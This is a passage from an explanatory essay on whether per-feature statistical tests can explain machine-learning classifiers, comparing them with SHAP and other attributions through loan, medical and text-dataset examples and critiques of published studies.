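Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have a good reply, which is that a list of the inputs a model depends on does not show what the model does with them. Suppose a regulator sees that the diagnostic classifier puts a large weight on sex and orders the hospital to remove it. With only the reading left, the classifier must either flag everyone at 13, including healthy men, or flag nobody at 13 and miss every ill woman. The weight on sex had made the decisions independent of sex. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about shortcut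 learning, in which a model relies on something that happens to accompany the class in the training data, such as a watermark on the images. Attribution scores alone cannot distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor.

Experiments that remove features do not settle the question either. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues calculated that deleting or shuffling a suppressor makes the predictions worse, so a method that credits suppressors will pass any check based on that decline. Benchmarks from researchers on the other side of the debate have the opposite bias. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends activation patterns to single decisions of non-linear models and reports fewer false positives than other methods, but credit for a suppressor is a false positive only if importance means association with the target.

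The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve everyone. A list of the features a classifier uses should include any suppressor it relies on, and a t-test that leaves one out is incomplete for that purpose. But the list should not be presented to a doctor as showing which features are connected with the disease.

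### The target and the output

A per-feature test on predicted classes does not fully satisfy either side, because it measures association with the model's output. The statistical association property concerns the target. The two can come apart, as they do for the classifier fitted to coin flips:

| Feature | Does changing it alone affect the output? | Is it associated with the predicted class? | Is it associated with the true class? |
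|---|---|---|---|
| Income, loan classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Years at address, loan classifier | No | Yes | Probably, through income |
| Normal level for the patient's sex, diagnostic classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Any of the ten features, classifier fitted to coin flips | Yes | Yes | No |

Activation patterns have the same limitation, since they also come from the model's output. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues therefore advise interpreting a pattern only together with the signal it belongs to. They also suggest that the classifier's accuracy may indicate whether the pattern is worth interpreting.

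An analyst can fill in the last two columns from recorded data, but the first column requires access to the classifier or strong assumptions about it. If the analyst has only the decisions, it can help to use tests that hold the other features fixed, which a later section covers.

### One applicant's refusal

Even if the significant features were exactly those the classifier used, they might not explain a particular decision. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has ever been bankrupt, whatever their income. The refused group will still have a much lower average income than the approved group, and both income and bankruptcy will be significant if there are enough applicants. But a woman with a high income and an old bankruptcy is refused because of the bankruptcy, so the lower average income of refused applicants doesn't explain her refusal.

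Proxies make this worse, as with the refused homeowner in the first section. If years at address is normally distributed in each group, about 31% of the refused applicants have lived at their address longer than the average approved applicant. For them, the significant difference is in the wrong direction. Moving house less often would not have helped the others either.

The diagnostic classifier is an extreme case. It flags the ill woman but not a healthy man with the same reading of 13. That reading is exactly halfway between the averages of the two groups, and the groups contain equal shares of men and women, so the table of group differences explains neither decision. The classifier flags her because 13 is high for a woman, which can only be determined from sex and the reading together.

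## What does a p-value show when there are very many instances or features?

A p-value depends on the number of instances as well as on the size of the difference. When the two classes are equally large, the t-statistic is approximately

t ≈ d√(n/4)

Here d is Cohen's d and n is the total number of instances. Years at address has a d of 0.49 across 200 applicants, so t is 0.49 × √50, or about 3.5, as in the loan table. With a million applicants, a d of only 0.01 would give a t of 5 and a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, yet a randomly chosen approved applicant would have a higher value than a randomly chosen refused one only 50.3% of the time.

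By the formula in the previous section, a feature reaches a d of 0.01 if its correlation with income is about 0.006. Most properties of a person are at least that strongly related to income. Medical researchers rarely have a million cases, but a classifier can often classify a million instances in minutes, and the analyst doesn't need to know their true classes. She can make almost any correlated feature significant by running the classifier on more data.

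*To P or not to P* (2013) defends the use of p-values with large samples, arguing that a large sample reliably gives a small p-value only if the null hypothesis is false, in which case a small p-value is the right result. That is true, but the analyst learns very little from rejecting the null hypothesis, because very few features have a difference of exactly zero. The paper also accepts that a small p-value can mislead when reported without the effect size and sample size.

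Statisticians have disagreed about whether the same p-value is more convincing in a large sample or a small one. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes Peto and colleagues, who thought a large trial gave stronger evidence that two treatments differ, and Bakan, who had more confidence in a small one because the effect had to be larger. Bakan is right about the size of the effect, since a p-value of 0.02 corresponds to a d of about 0.33 with 200 instances but only 0.005 with a million.

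### P-values of zero in a cancer registry

In *Machine learning for predicting survival of colorectal cancer patients*, Cardoso, Parro and colleagues (2023) used hospital records of 31,916 patients from the Brazilian state of São Paulo to train models that predict five outcomes, including death from cancer and five-year survival. They also ran a chi-squared test of each of the 25 features against each outcome. These tests used the patients' true classes, but sample size affects tests on predicted classes in the same way.

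For death from cancer, 14 of the 25 p-values appear as 0.00, including those for clinical stage, education and the regional health department. Clinical stage was the most important feature in the models, but its p-value of 0.00 does not distinguish it from the other 13. More decimal places would help only partly, because the features have different numbers of categories. In very large data sets, p-values can also be too small for the computer to distinguish from 0. *A comparison of marker gene selection methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* reports that many methods returned p-values of exactly 0, and attributes the tiny values to large samples and double dipping.

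The p-value for the association between a patient's sex and death from cancer is 7.1 × 10⁻⁶. If this came from an ordinary chi-squared test on all 31,916 patients, Cramér's V is only about 0.025. In the loan table, home ownership has a V of 0.18 and a p-value of 0.011. So home ownership has an association about seven times as strong, but a p-value about 1,500 times as large.

The large p-values in the registry table are also hard to interpret. Age has a p-value of 0.206 for death from cancer, yet it was among the five most important features of the best model, according to SHAP. Age may matter mainly in combination with other features, or the test may have lost power by treating each age as a separate category.

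Three other features, which count the days between consultation, diagnosis and treatment, have p-values of 1.00 for all five outcomes. If a feature is unrelated to an outcome, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it rounds to 1.00 only about once in 200 tests. Fifteen such values suggest a problem with the calculation, though Cardoso and colleagues interpret values close to one as showing no relationship.

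### Intervals and margins

An effect size with a confidence interval avoids most of this problem. For two equally large classes and a fairly small difference, the 95% interval for d is roughly d ± 4/√n. With a million instances, a d of 0.01 has an interval from 0.006 to 0.014, so the difference is real but negligible. With 200 applicants, the interval for years at address runs from about 0.21 to 0.77, which is much wider but still excludes a negligible difference.

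The interval accounts for only chance variation between samples. With a million instances, an unrepresentative sample or a few thousand duplicated records can easily cause an error larger than ±0.004.

An analyst who needs a yes-or-no answer can choose the smallest difference that would matter and test against that instead of zero. In a minimum-effect test, the null hypothesis is that the true difference is no larger than this margin. Suppose she decides in advance that differences below 0.2 standard deviations don't matter. For years at address, the margin is 0.2 × 0.97, or about 0.19, and she subtracts it from the observed difference before dividing by the standard error:

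t = (0.48 − 0.19) / 0.137 ≈ 2.1

The one-sided p-value is about 0.02, so years at address passes the test. For home ownership, she might set a margin of 10 percentage points. The observed difference is 18 points with a standard error of about 7, so the p-value is about 0.13. Home ownership differs significantly from zero, but the data don't show that the difference is larger than 10 points.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, rather than zero. The analyst runs one test against the upper margin and one against the lower, and both must be significant. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. A d of 0.01 from a million instances would pass easily with margins of ±0.1. The adverbs in Georgiou's ten essays would fail because their interval was so wide.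 An equivalence test can therefore support the claim that two classes hardly differ, which an ordinary non-significant result cannot.

*Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) describes an experiment on extrasensory perception that shows why the margin matters. The experiment tested whether a "gifted" person could shift the balance of a stream of random zeros and ones. In 104,490,000 trials, the success rate was 50.018%, and the p-value for a difference from 50% was 0.0003. A slight fault in the equipment could have produced the same result. The 95% interval runs from 50.008% to 50.027%, so the deviation would count as too small to matter in an equivalence test with a margin as small as 0.1 percentage points.

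The margin depends on the purpose of the analysis, so no formula can supply it. A regulator looking for sex discrimination might care about a difference of two percentage points that a marketing department would ignore. The analyst also has to set the margin before seeing the results, or she can choose one that gives the answer she wants. A margin also doesn't remove proxy features such as years at address, which passed the minimum-effect test.

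### Correcting for many tests

If a feature doesn't differ between the classes, its p-value has a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower. With m₀ such features, the expected number of false positives is 0.05 × m₀, whether or not the features are correlated. An analyst who tests 300 such features should expect 15 to be significant. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^m₀, which is 64% for 20 features.

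Suppose the analyst tests eight more features of the loan applicants and sorts them by p-value:

| Rank | Feature | P-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Savings | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | Education | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | Length of employment | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | Number of dependants | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
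| 5 | Age | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | Region | 0.21 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | Marital status | 0.48 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | Number of bank cards | 0.74 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the top five features are significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/8, or about 0.0063. Only savings is significant at that level. Each unrelated feature now has about a 0.63% chance of a false positive, so the chance of any false positive among the eight is at most 5%.

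Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Savings and education pass, but length of employment fails because its p-value of 0.020 is above 0.05/6, or about 0.0083.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features declared significant. The cut-off for rank j is 0.05 × j/8. The analyst finds the lowest row in the table whose p-value is at or below its own cut-off, then declares that feature and every feature above it significant. Here that row is the number of dependants, so four features pass. One of them is length of employment, even though its p-value is above its own cut-off. The reasoning is that eight unrelated features would produce on average 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 p-values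 below the fourth cut-off, 0.025, and 0.2 is 5% of the four features that passed.

*Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points out that the method is slightly stricter than it needs to be. If the tests are independent, the actual false discovery rate is 5% multiplied by the share of features that truly don't differ.

These corrections guard against differences that arise by chance, but do very little about real differences that are trivially small. With 1,000 features, Bonferroni raises the cut-off for t from 1.96 to about 4.06. A feature with a d of 0.01 then typically needs about 660,000 instances to become significant instead of 154,000, and an analyst who can run the classifier on as many instances as she likes can easily reach that number.

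### What correlated features do to the corrections

Bonferroni and Holm keep their guarantee however the features are correlated, but they can become too strict. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* explains this with duplicates, which add no information but increase the number of tests. If the loan records contain age in months as well as in years, there are nine tests instead of eight. Holm's second cut-off becomes 0.05/8, so education is no longer significant. The number of significant features under Benjamini–Hochberg also drops from four to two.

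For independent tests and many positively correlated ones, Benjamini–Hochberg limits the share of false discoveries, but only on average over many data sets. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) examined individual data sets in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*. They simulated biological data and shuffled the group labels of real data, so that no feature truly differed between groups. In more than 95% of the data sets, the method correctly reported nothing. In some of the others, it declared as many as 20% of the features significant, and in data on metabolites, the small molecules produced by the body's chemistry, the share sometimes reached about 85%.

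This happens because correlated features tend to be significant together. If approved applicants happen to have slightly more savings in one sample, they will also have more investments, more interest income and larger deposits. If forty significant features are closely related, they provide little more evidence than one, and they could all be false positives.

Kanduri and colleagues also found that Bonferroni and Holm produced few false positives but missed the most real differences. The Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which allows for any kind of dependence between tests, and a resampling method were in between. Benjamini–Yekutieli divides each Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 2.7 for eight tests, and would leave only savings significant in the loan example. An analyst can also shuffle the predicted classes many times, keeping each applicant's features together,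 and count how many features are significant each time.

### Competency problems

Text data sets combine both difficulties, since they can have hundreds of thousands of instances and tens of thousands of words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a per-feature test to find words in such data sets that predict the recorded label on their own, because a model can learn these words instead of learning to understand language. Their main example is SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

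They argue that in a real test of language understanding, no single word should provide any information about the label. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative film review, for example after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. Their null hypothesis is therefore that each label is equally likely for texts containing a given word. The test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a particular label, and p₀ is the expected share, one third for SNLI. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,381 SNLI training examples containing "nobody", of which 2,368 were contradictions. That gives a z of about 68.

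Gardner and colleagues used a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words, which requires a z of nearly 5. To be significant, a word must then have the same label about 57% of the time if it occurs 100 times, but only 36% of the time if it occurs 10,000 times.

They also showed why such words are almost unavoidable. Suppose that someone collecting reviews discards each negative one containing "amazing" with probability r. If the word is equally common in positive and negative reviews to begin with, she keeps an average of 1 − r negative reviews containing it for every positive one, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r), or 52.6% when r is 0.1. Collecting more reviews this way doesn't change the share, but it shrinks the standard error, so z grows with the square root of n, the number of occurrences. When r is 0.1, the expected z reaches the strict cut-off after about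 8,900 occurrences. Any bias becomes detectable with enough reviews, though an r of 0.01 would take nearly a million occurrences.

In SNLI, very many words were significant. They included obvious ones such as "nobody", but also common words with only a slight imbalance, such as "for" and "to", which had the highest z-values for the neutral label. A random sample of 24% of the data had far fewer significant words. Gardner and colleagues take this as support for their argument, but it also means that the number of significant words is a poor measure of a data set's bias unless the data sets being compared are the same size.

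They then checked whether models had learned these associations by giving them single-word inputs. A model trained on SNLI gave the entailment label (the first sentence implies the second) a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with it than for the 50 least associated. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

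Other researchers have used the test to check new data sets. *CKBP v2* (2023) found 83 significant items in a vocabulary of 3,852. *Jamp* (2023) ran the test while generating examples for a Japanese data set and changed words and sentence templates that revealed the label.

### Does the label depend on the word?

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied that a correlation between a word and a label is a poor guide to whether the label depends on the word. Suppose reviewers like pizza more than sushi. "Pizza" will then correlate with positive reviews, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't make the review negative.

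The reverse is also possible. Suppose half of all positive reviews say "was great" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half of all negative reviews say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't great". As with the addresses in the fraud example, each word is equally common in both classes, yet replacing any one of them with its opposite changes the review's class.

Eisenstein adds that the correlations disappear only if everything balances exactly, which almost never happens in real text. The test therefore can't separate harmful correlations from harmless ones without knowledge of the task, such as that an actor's name shouldn't affect whether a review is positive. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) similarly distinguish a director's name, which a model should ignore, from "not", which it has to take into account even though the word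 alone doesn't determine the label.

Removing the correlations from the training data has also proved difficult. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that a model can still memorise word pairs after all single words have been balanced, and that balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. Serrano and colleagues reweighted training examples to reduce thousands of correlations between words and labels. The resulting models were somewhat less biased but still showed strong evidence of bias, and the reweighting had strengthened correlations between word pairs and labels.

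In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) combined statistical tests with experiments on the classifier. They had a language model propose patterns that might give away the label, then tested each with Fisher's exact test and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Patterns also needed a minimum odds ratio (the odds of the label with the pattern, divided by the odds without it) and had to pass again on separate data. For the ten patterns that remained in a data set similar to SNLI, they removed the pattern from texts without changing the correct label and measured how the classifier's output changed.

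The classifier BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa on only six. Neither depended on a pattern with an odds ratio of 10, in which one sentence contains "always" or "every" and the other "never" or "no". The count for BERT may be too high, because the edits removed several patterns at once when they occurred together. In film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment features tested affected the classifier. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they probably replaced one word of praise with another. The result suggests that the classifier doesn't need any particular one of these words, though it may still use words of praise.

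## Do the tests agree with feature attributions on real classifiers?

Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained five models to predict death in hospital. They used the age, sex, vital signs and blood counts of 4,377 adults with COVID-19, recorded at five Brazilian hospitals between March and August 2020. Of these patients, 28% died. The models did about equally well overall, with an AUC of 0.85 or 0.86. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.) But the models disagreed about 22% of the patients in the test set. All five were right about 66.5% of them, and all five were wrong about 11.5%.

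The study compared patients whom every model classified correctly with those whom every model misclassified, testing each feature separately. Eight of the 22 features differed significantly: age, respiratory rate, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), platelets, neutrophils, lymphocytes, red blood cell count and average red blood cell volume. The study reports that these results are consistent with the models' Shapley values.

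The tests and the Shapley values largely agree on which features are important. Seven of the eight significant features are among the ten with the highest average Shapley values, whereas eight features picked at random from the 22 would typically include only three or four of those ten. The exception is red cell volume. Total white cell count, monocytes and the variation in red cell size are also in the top ten but were not significant.

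### A paired test without pairs

The study reports using a paired t-test for features with equal variances. This test needs matched pairs of values, such as each person's blood pressure before and after treatment, and tests whether the average difference is zero. The test set had about 1,313 patients, so the groups contained roughly 873 and 151 people. A paired t-test cannot compare groups of different sizes, and most statistical software returns an error if someone tries.

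The team most likely ran an ordinary Student's t-test and misnamed it, which would not affect the results for age, lymphocytes and red cell volume. If it instead matched each misclassified patient with a similar correctly classified one, the results would depend on how it matched them, but the study describes no matching. Readers cannot recalculate the results to find out which test the team used, because the study names the significant features without giving their p-values or effect sizes.

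The study switched to the Mann–Whitney test for features with unequal variances, but Zimmerman's simulations showed that this test does not solve the problem. Welch's t-test would have suited all the features, whether or not their variances were equal.

### Errors among the dead and among the survivors

A larger problem is that both groups mix patients who died with patients who survived. Those who died were 12.6 years older on average. Suppose half of the always-misclassified patients died, compared with a quarter of the others. The always-misclassified group would then be about three years older even if age were unrelated to errors among patients with the same outcome. In groups of this size, a three-year gap gives a p-value of about 0.04.

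Mixing patients who died with patients who survived can also hide a feature that the models use. A model that relies on age will tend to miss young patients who die and raise false alarms about old patients who survive. Among patients who died, those it misclassifies are therefore younger than those it classifies correctly, while among survivors they are older, and the two differences can cancel. This may be why three of the features with high Shapley values were not significant.

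Differences between the hospitals add another complication. When Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho trained separate models for each hospital, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73 at the two hospitals with the highest death rates and between 0.82 and 0.90 at the other three. If the combined models' errors are also concentrated at those two hospitals, the groups will tend to differ in anything that is unusual about those hospitals' patients.

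The overlap with the Shapley values is therefore weak evidence about what the models use. All seven shared features plausibly help predict death, so a model will tend to use them, and they will also differ between any two groups with different death rates. Red cell volume may have been significant because laboratories calculate it by dividing by the red cell count. It could also be a false positive, because 22 uncorrected tests produce about one false positive on average when nothing differs.

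### Caregivers the model misjudged

Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2021) kept the true classes separate in *Prediction of caregiver quality of life in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and most patients depend on a relative or friend for care. The team interviewed 90 pairs of patients and caregivers in Ireland up to three times and trained a model to flag caregivers with a low quality of life (6 or below on a scale from 0 to 10). For the version intended for clinics, the team chose ten features by their SHAP values.

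Among caregivers with a low quality of life, the team compared those the model flagged (true positives) with those it missed (false negatives). Among the rest, it compared those the model wrongly flagged (false positives) with those it correctly left alone (true negatives). It used Mann–Whitney tests for numeric features and chi-squared tests for categories and ratings. These are some of the results, with medians for the numeric features:

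| Feature | Low quality of life: flagged / not flagged | P-value | High quality of life: flagged / not flagged | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of care per week | 44 / 29.5 | 0.036 | 50 / 14 | 0.002 |
| Caregiver's age | 57 / 62.5 | 0.394 | 51.5 / 58.9 | 0.205 |
| Patient's age at onset | 62 / 61.2 | 0.311 | 54.9 / 59.9 | 0.041 |
| Patient's ability to cut food | | 0.003 | | 0.045 |
| Patient's ability to dress | | 0.017 | | 0.038 |
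| Patient's ability to walk | | 0.239 | | 0.12 |

The tests and the SHAP values agree on hours of care. In the SHAP values, hours had one of the two largest effects on the model's output, and more hours pushed it towards predicting a low quality of life. In the tests, the flagged caregivers worked longer hours in both comparisons.

Caregiver's age was also among the more important features according to SHAP, but neither test was significant, probably because the sample was small. The test set had 47 interviews, and the reported recall and precision imply 23 true positives, 6 false negatives, 9 false positives and 9 true negatives. The flagged caregivers were five to eight years younger in both comparisons, so the tests may have missed a real difference.

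The patient's age at onset is the most interesting case because SHAP and the test disagree on its direction. In SHAP, a later onset pushes the model towards predicting a low quality of life, but among caregivers with a high quality of life, the model tended to flag those whose patients fell ill earlier. Correlated features can cause such a reversal, as in the loan classifier that penalises years at address but approves people who have stayed longer. Here the patient's age may be correlated with the caregiver's, since many caregivers are spouses, and the model tended to flag younger caregivers. However, the p-value of 0.041 is weak evidence because the team ran twenty tests.

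The chi-squared results are even less reliable. Each rating of a patient's abilities has five possible values, so if the tests used only the 47 test interviews, six false negatives give an average expected count of 1.2 per value. Several interviews also came from the same pair, and the random split could put one in the training data and another in the test data.

### What caused the errors?

Antoniadi and colleagues conclude that hours of care and the patient's ability to cut food and to walk are "responsible for" both kinds of error. Walking seems to have been listed by mistake, since it was not significant in either comparison, while dressing was significant in both. The word "responsible" is a more basic problem.

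These tests compare examples from one true class that the model assigned to different classes, so a feature the model relies on will tend to differ between the groups, whether or not relying on it is a mistake. The loan classifier uses only income. Among the people who repaid their loans, income perfectly separates the 300 it wrongly refused from the 450 it approved. This explains why the classifier refused the 300, but not why they repaid on a low income. It also doesn't show that the classifier would make fewer errors without income.

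The same applies to hours of care. The model missed caregivers who worked relatively short hours and were unhappy anyway. Perhaps they had money troubles, which the clinical version does not measure, or were having a bad day when interviewed. Antoniadi and colleagues mention subjective ratings, outliers and the small sample as possible causes. To find out whether the model relies too heavily on hours of care, they would have to retrain it without that feature, or limit its influence, and count the errors on new caregivers.

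The tests are still useful as a warning. A clinician who knows the model tends to miss unhappy caregivers with short hours can ask those caregivers directly.

### Testing the attributions

Some researchers run the tests on the attributions instead of the raw features. This looks like an improvement in the loan example, because the proxies have interventional Shapley values of zero and so no longer appear in the table.

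In *Early Prediction of Cardiac Arrest in the Intensive Care Unit*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. TabNet processes an instance in several steps, and at each step a mask determines how much of each feature the network uses. Combining the masks gives an attribution for each feature of each instance. The team took the 25 features with the highest average attributions and compared their values in patients who had a cardiac arrest and patients who did not, using t-tests corrected for the false discovery rate. The two groups differed significantly on 20 of the 25 features.

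The null hypothesis is that the network gives a feature the same average weight in both groups of patients. Rejecting it does not show that the feature's values differ between the groups, or that the feature matters to the network. If the network relied heavily on heart rate for all patients, heart rate would have a high attribution in both groups and the test would show no difference. The five features without a significant difference are among the 25 that the network weights most.

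The groups are also defined by whether patients actually had an arrest, rather than by the model's output. This matters more than usual because 77% of the model's alarms in this database were false. A comparison of patients with and without an arrest is therefore weak evidence about what separates hours with an alarm from hours without one.

The study's p-values probably rest on an inflated sample size. In its table of patient characteristics, the average respiratory rate is 21.26 breaths per minute for the 77 intensive-care stays with an arrest and 20.99 for the 1,474 without, with standard deviations of about 5.7 and a p-value below 0.001. If each stay counted once, t would be about 0.4 and the p-value about 0.7. The test must have used something more numerous than stays, most likely hourly records. The model makes a prediction every hour from the previous 12 hours, so consecutive records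 share 11 hours of data. If the tests on the masks also used these records, their p-values are far too small too.

### CLE-SH

*CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) found that biomedical researchers rarely test SHAP values statistically. Of 33 papers from one week in April 2024, only one applied any statistics to SHAP values, and it did so for another purpose. Most of the papers that plotted only some features chose a round number, such as 10 or 20, without giving a reason.

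CLE-SH is a Python package that automates the tests. It first ranks the features by their average absolute SHAP value and tests each feature against the next one down to decide where to cut the list. For a feature with two categories, it tests whether the average SHAP value in each category differs from zero and whether the categories differ from each other. It uses t-tests if the values pass a Shapiro–Wilk test for normality, and Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney tests otherwise. For features with more categories, it uses analysis of variance or its rank-based counterpart, the Kruskal–Wallis test. For continuous features, it fits a straight line, a quadratic curve and an S-shaped curve, and keeps the best significant fit. It then reports the results in sentences.

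CLE-SH's ranking step sometimes treats paired values as independent, which is the opposite of the COVID-19 study's mistake. The SHAP values of two features are paired because every instance has both, and CLE-SH rightly uses a paired t-test when the values look normal. Otherwise it uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which treats them as independent groups.

The p-values are harder to interpret. Once the model and the background data are fixed, an exact calculation gives an applicant the same SHAP values every time, so they contain no measurement noise. Suppose the lender changes the loan classifier's score to income plus 0.001 for owning a home. If 51% of applicants own their homes, every owner gets a SHAP value of +0.00049 for home ownership and every non-owner gets −0.00051. The analyst could find the size of the effect by comparing one owner with one non-owner. Because the values don't vary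 within either group, even a small sample gives a tiny p-value for a feature that almost never affects a decision.

In more complicated models, a feature's SHAP value depends on the other features and does vary. The test then checks whether the average over the population of instances is zero, which is sensible for one fixed model but doesn't show whether a retrained model would use the feature. In CLE-SH's demonstrations, the SHAP values come from five models, each trained on a different four-fifths of the data, so the tests mix variation between patients with variation between models. PowerSHAP, another method that the CLE-SH paper describes, comes closer to testing the training process. It adds a random noise feature to the data, repeats the procedure many times, and checks whether a feature's SHAP values are consistently higher than those of the noise.

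The results also suggest that the tests in CLE-SH rule out very little. On five biomedical data sets with between 198 and 2,009 instances, the package found a significant curve for all 51 continuous features it examined in detail. On two of the data sets, the feature-selection step kept every feature. Kim, Lee and Seo warn that large samples can make negligible effects significant, and they intend the package for early exploration only.

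The curves and groupings are more informative than the p-values. In data on metabolic syndrome, SHAP values plotted against waist circumference followed a different curve for each sex, which a t-test on waist circumference could not have revealed.

### A threshold for importance

Fievet and Hergalant's *XAItest* provides an R package that puts both kinds of result in one table. For each feature, the package can list p-values from t-tests and similar methods beside SHAP values, random-forest importance and scores from LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. The tests use the true classes, so they may disagree with the attributions because the model's output differs from those classes, as well as because the methods differ.

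The package also tries to convert a significance level into an importance threshold. It can add a simulated feature with a p-value just below 0.05, train the models with it included, and measure its importance. The threshold is the lowest importance among the features that pass the significance test.

A single correlated feature can make this threshold useless. In the loan data, years at address is significant but has a Shapley value of zero, so the threshold would be zero and every feature would reach it. The example in the package's manual shows the opposite case, in which a made-up feature has an adjusted p-value of 0.9 but the highest importance. An analyst who found such a feature in real data should suspect a suppressor or an interaction before dismissing either result.

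### The same measure on the data and on the forecasts

Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association*, compare the true and predicted classes directly. Their Xi-method divides a feature's values into intervals, compares the share of each class within an interval with its share overall, and averages the differences. In the simplest version, the difference for one interval is

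Σ |share of the class in the interval − share of the class overall|

with the sum taken over the classes. For the loan classifier's decisions, home ownership scores 0.18 and income scores 1, the highest possible value for two equally large classes. In the population, the measure is zero only if the feature and the class are independent, so unlike a t-test it can detect an anomaly detector that flags both ends of a feature. It would still miss the addresses in the exclusive-or example.

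The team calculated the measure once with the true classes and again with the model's predictions. On 4,898 wines, a random forest predicted quality from eleven chemical features with 66% accuracy, and the two feature rankings had a correlation of 0.955. The correlation was 0.997 for a neural network that sorted images of clothing with 94% accuracy, and 0.923 for a simple text classifier with 65% accuracy.

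Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that the features that matter in the wine data also matter to the model. The comparison with permutation importance, the shuffling method from the first section, makes this less certain. The permutation ranking had a correlation of 0.709 with the measure computed on the model's forecasts and 0.791 with the measure computed on the true classes. The measure that used the forecasts was therefore no closer to the model's reliance on its features than the one that ignored the model.

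All the methods put alcohol first. They disagreed about density, which was among the top three features by association but much lower by permutation importance. The likely cause is that density and alcohol are correlated. Alcohol is lighter than water, so stronger wines tend to be less dense, and shuffling density may barely affect the predictions of a model that also uses alcohol content. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives two highly correlated features similar scores even when the class depends on only one of them.

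In the text example, the attribution method was the one that failed. Permutation importance was zero for all of the about 8,300 words, although words were the classifier's only features. Most words are absent from most passages, so shuffling one word's column changes very little, and the other words make up for any loss. The association measure gave a more plausible result, ranking "tao" first for predicting the *Tao Te Ching*.

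### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, construct a case in which a per-feature comparison gives a sensible answer about a disease and the Shapley values look absurd. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose level is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes.

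A t-test on carbohydrate, a suppressor, finds no difference between the true classes because the amount eaten at breakfast (C) is unrelated to who has diabetes. If the model subtracts 0.4C from the glucose level, the test finds no difference between the predicted classes either, because the adjusted level depends only on diabetes and noise.

If a patient has a glucose level of 137 and nobody knows what she ate, the probability of diabetes is about 47%. After a breakfast with 60 units of carbohydrate it is about 81%, and after one with 100 units it is below 1%, because the breakfast explains the high reading. For the 100-unit breakfast, the observational Shapley value is about −0.23 for carbohydrate and +0.09 for glucose. Someone who read these scores as medical findings would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

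Martin and Haufe don't recommend going back to testing one feature at a time, because that misses features that are informative only together. (Their example, the product of two independent variables that are 0 or 1, does not work as printed because the first variable is informative on its own. The product is 1 half the time when that variable is 1 and never when it is 0. The example does work if the values are −1 and 1.) Their causal context Shapley values instead change how the calculation treats the other features. Carbohydrate is scored as if the glucose level had been *set* rather than observed. Setting the level breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrate adds no information about diabetes and gets a score of zero.

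This brings the attribution for carbohydrate back into agreement with the t-test, but the analyst must know which features cause which, and the method assumes there are no hidden common causes. The scores also no longer add up to the prediction. For the patient who ate the large breakfast, glucose keeps its +0.09 and carbohydrate gets zero, although her predicted probability of diabetes is 14 percentage points *below* the average. A doctor would still need to know about the breakfast to understand why the prediction was low.

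## Can the tests explain classifiers that read text and images?

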